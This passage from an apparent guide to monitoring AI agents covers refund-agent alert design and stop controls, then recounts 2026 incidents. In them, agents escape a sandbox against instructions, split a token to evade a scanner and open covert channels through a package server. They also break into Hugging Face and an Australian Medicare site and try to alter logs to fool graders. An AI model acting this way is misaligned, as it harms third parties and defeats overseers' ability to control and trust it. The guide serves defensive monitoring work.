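| Finished refunds | A wrong refund that the agent reported as correct | Check every refund in the small release and a random 20 a week afterwards |
| Forbidden actions | Attempts to exceed the agent's permissions | Count blocked attempts as well as successful ones |
| Tool use | A search for a way around an obstacle | Flag tools, addresses and sequences of calls that are new |
| Human overrides | Errors that staff correct without reporting | Record each correction and the reason |
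| Cost | Loops and needless work | Limit the tokens and tool calls for each refund |
| Incoming requests | Cases that the tests left out | Compare order ages, amounts and languages with the test tasks |

Some of these signals matter more when several agents share a task. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent operations describes agents that keep handing work to helper agents until they reach a limit, and groups of agents that flood each other with messages. Both would suddenly raise the cost. The survey also describes agents that stop too early, which would make the cost unusually low.

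A change in a rate is hard to detect in a small release. Suppose the agent handles 35 refunds a week and staff normally override 10% of them. An alert set at eight or more overrides a week would go off by chance about once a year. If the override rate rose to 25%, the alert would have a 68% chance of going off each week.

Many teams rely on people to watch their agents. Measuring Agents in Production, cited earlier for its case studies, also surveyed 306 practitioners and found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation and that 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The respondents were volunteers describing their own systems in 2025, so the figures may not fit the longer-running agents companies have introduced since. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which documents 30 agents, found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluation. It relied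 on public material and correspondence with developers, so it can't show what companies monitor privately.

### Choosing when to raise an alert

A more sensitive alert misses fewer harmful runs but interrupts staff more often. Because harm is rare, most alerts will be false even if the monitor is accurate. The table shows two settings of a hypothetical monitor over 10,000 runs, ten of them harmful.

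| Setting | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (flags 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones) | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Strict (flags 60% and 0.1%) | 6 | 10 | 38% |

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the sensitive setting adds about 15.5 hours of work and finds three more harmful runs. It is worth using if each harmful run found saves the shop more than about five hours of staff time.

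This assumes that staff check the hundredth alert as carefully as the first. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. If staff acted on only half of the real alerts in the longer list, they would stop 4.5 harmful runs on average, compared with six if they acted on every real alert in the shorter list.

The shop can use different settings for different problems. A suspected refund to the wrong payment should pause the agent at once, since a false alarm causes only a short delay. An unusually long run could go on a list that someone reads the next morning.

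### Stop controls

A stop control, like a confirmation rule, should work outside the agent so that it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. It should revoke the agent's credential, end the runs in progress and send new requests to staff. It should also list the unfinished runs so that staff can ask the payment company which refunds went through.

Anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent, but only its owner should be able to restart it. The shop can also make the credential expire every 15 minutes unless the monitoring program renews it. If that program crashes, the agent can't issue refunds unwatched for more than 15 minutes.

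The faster an agent acts, the faster the control must work. At the shop's rate of 50 refunds a day, an hour's delay would allow about two more refunds. An agent that issued 50 a minute could issue 3,000 in that hour.

### How OpenAI restored a paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal release of a model that could work alone for long periods. The release revealed problems the company's tests had missed. In one run, the model had instructions to post its results from a public programming contest only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

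In another run, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two pieces and had its program join them later, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Checking actions one at a time can miss this because each step may look acceptable.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep following instructions in long runs.

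Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it began restoring access, and kept adjusting the monitor to reduce needless interruptions.

The sequence of pause, repair, replay and limited return is a useful model for other teams. OpenAI's account is weak evidence that the monitor works, because it doesn't say how many cases, catches or false alarms there were. OpenAI also notes that a replayed run may not attempt the same unwanted action again.

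One of the misses rated low in severity was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on the pod (a group of containers) where it was working. The command timed out before it ran. A team reviewing its own misses should rate them by what the action would have done, because counting a harmful action as minor when it fails by chance makes the monitor look better than it is.

### The Hugging Face attack

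OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that a lack of alerts only partly explains the delay.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were not supposed to have internet access. They could download software packages from an internal server called Artifactory, and they found ways to use that server to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, where they looked for answers to the test.

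| Date | What staff or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to the test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
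| 5 July | An alert followed the server's failure, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weaknesses, and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests related to account permissions | OpenAI stopped the test and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July through the rebuilt server. About 35 hours earlier, three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed. Blocked requests like these are worth an alert.

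The 19 July alert was partly luck, because it came from agents that had begun attacking OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in after it found Hugging Face credentials among their files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

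OpenAI had the records it needed to recognise the problem, but before the attack it had monitored written reasoning mainly in internal coding work, not in research runs like these. It later searched the agents' written reasoning, actions and outputs across millions of runs. Some agents had tried to alter their logs to hide cheating from the automatic graders, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

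OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this estimate, and it gives no false alarm rate. An earlier warning might not have been enough, since the test continued after the 27 June alert, two weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

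Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have required a pause after the 27 June alert, because responders had confirmed that the agents were misusing the server. OpenAI is also setting out who may decide to pause or restart work, and is developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

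OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, and by 23 July it had reports that all work with the family of research models involved had ended. But another version from the same family was still in use, and OpenAI shut it down on 29 July. A team therefore needs a list of everywhere an agent and its model are running before it has to stop them.

OpenAI is the only source for much of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents over six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

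They studied the agents' behaviour, so they provide little independent evidence on how staff handled the alerts. They say their review covered 26 June to 13 July, although Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. In a later article, Fortune adds that the review left out the separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, which set off the 19 July alert.

### The Medicare portal

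No one outside OpenAI knew about the second case for months. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament.

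The agent had first failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare website's server, where it read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The defence minister said the website held only aggregate data on healthcare use, with no individual medical histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

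| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI found the incident and had documented it by the end of this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the Australian government |
| 10 to 11 September | 1.5 days | OpenAI's email sat unread in a mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the weakness |

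In the first period, the runs were recorded, but monitoring failed to catch the incident. OpenAI found it by searching back through what it described as billions of test and training runs. Anthropic had found its own break-ins the same way, in stored runs that nobody had yet searched for the problem.

Better monitoring would not have shortened the second period, because OpenAI already knew. A team can reduce that kind of delay by deciding in advance who will tell an affected organisation, how soon and through which contact. OpenAI's email reached the right agency, but nobody there read it for a day and a half, so a team should also ask for a reply and telephone if none comes.

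The Australian government's systems also failed to detect the agent, although they had blocked some of its requests. Jose and Thomas report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had got around those blocks, and that the investigation would examine why the government had noticed nothing. Albanese gave the 18 June date in remarks quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, which also reports that Services Australia informed the national cybersecurity centre on 15 September, the day it confirmed the weakness.

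Neither case involved an agent doing a customer's work. The Hugging Face agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and so did the Medicare agent, according to Information Age. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a refund agent would break into another system. They are better evidence about delays in finding and reporting problems, because a shop can also store traces that nobody reads, or take weeks to tell the customer about a problem it has noticed.

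The Australian government's review of the breach led to 18 recommendations, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. One would require companies to report AI safety incidents within fixed time limits. That would address the 29 days directly, but not the first 54 if the limits run only from when a company learns of an incident.
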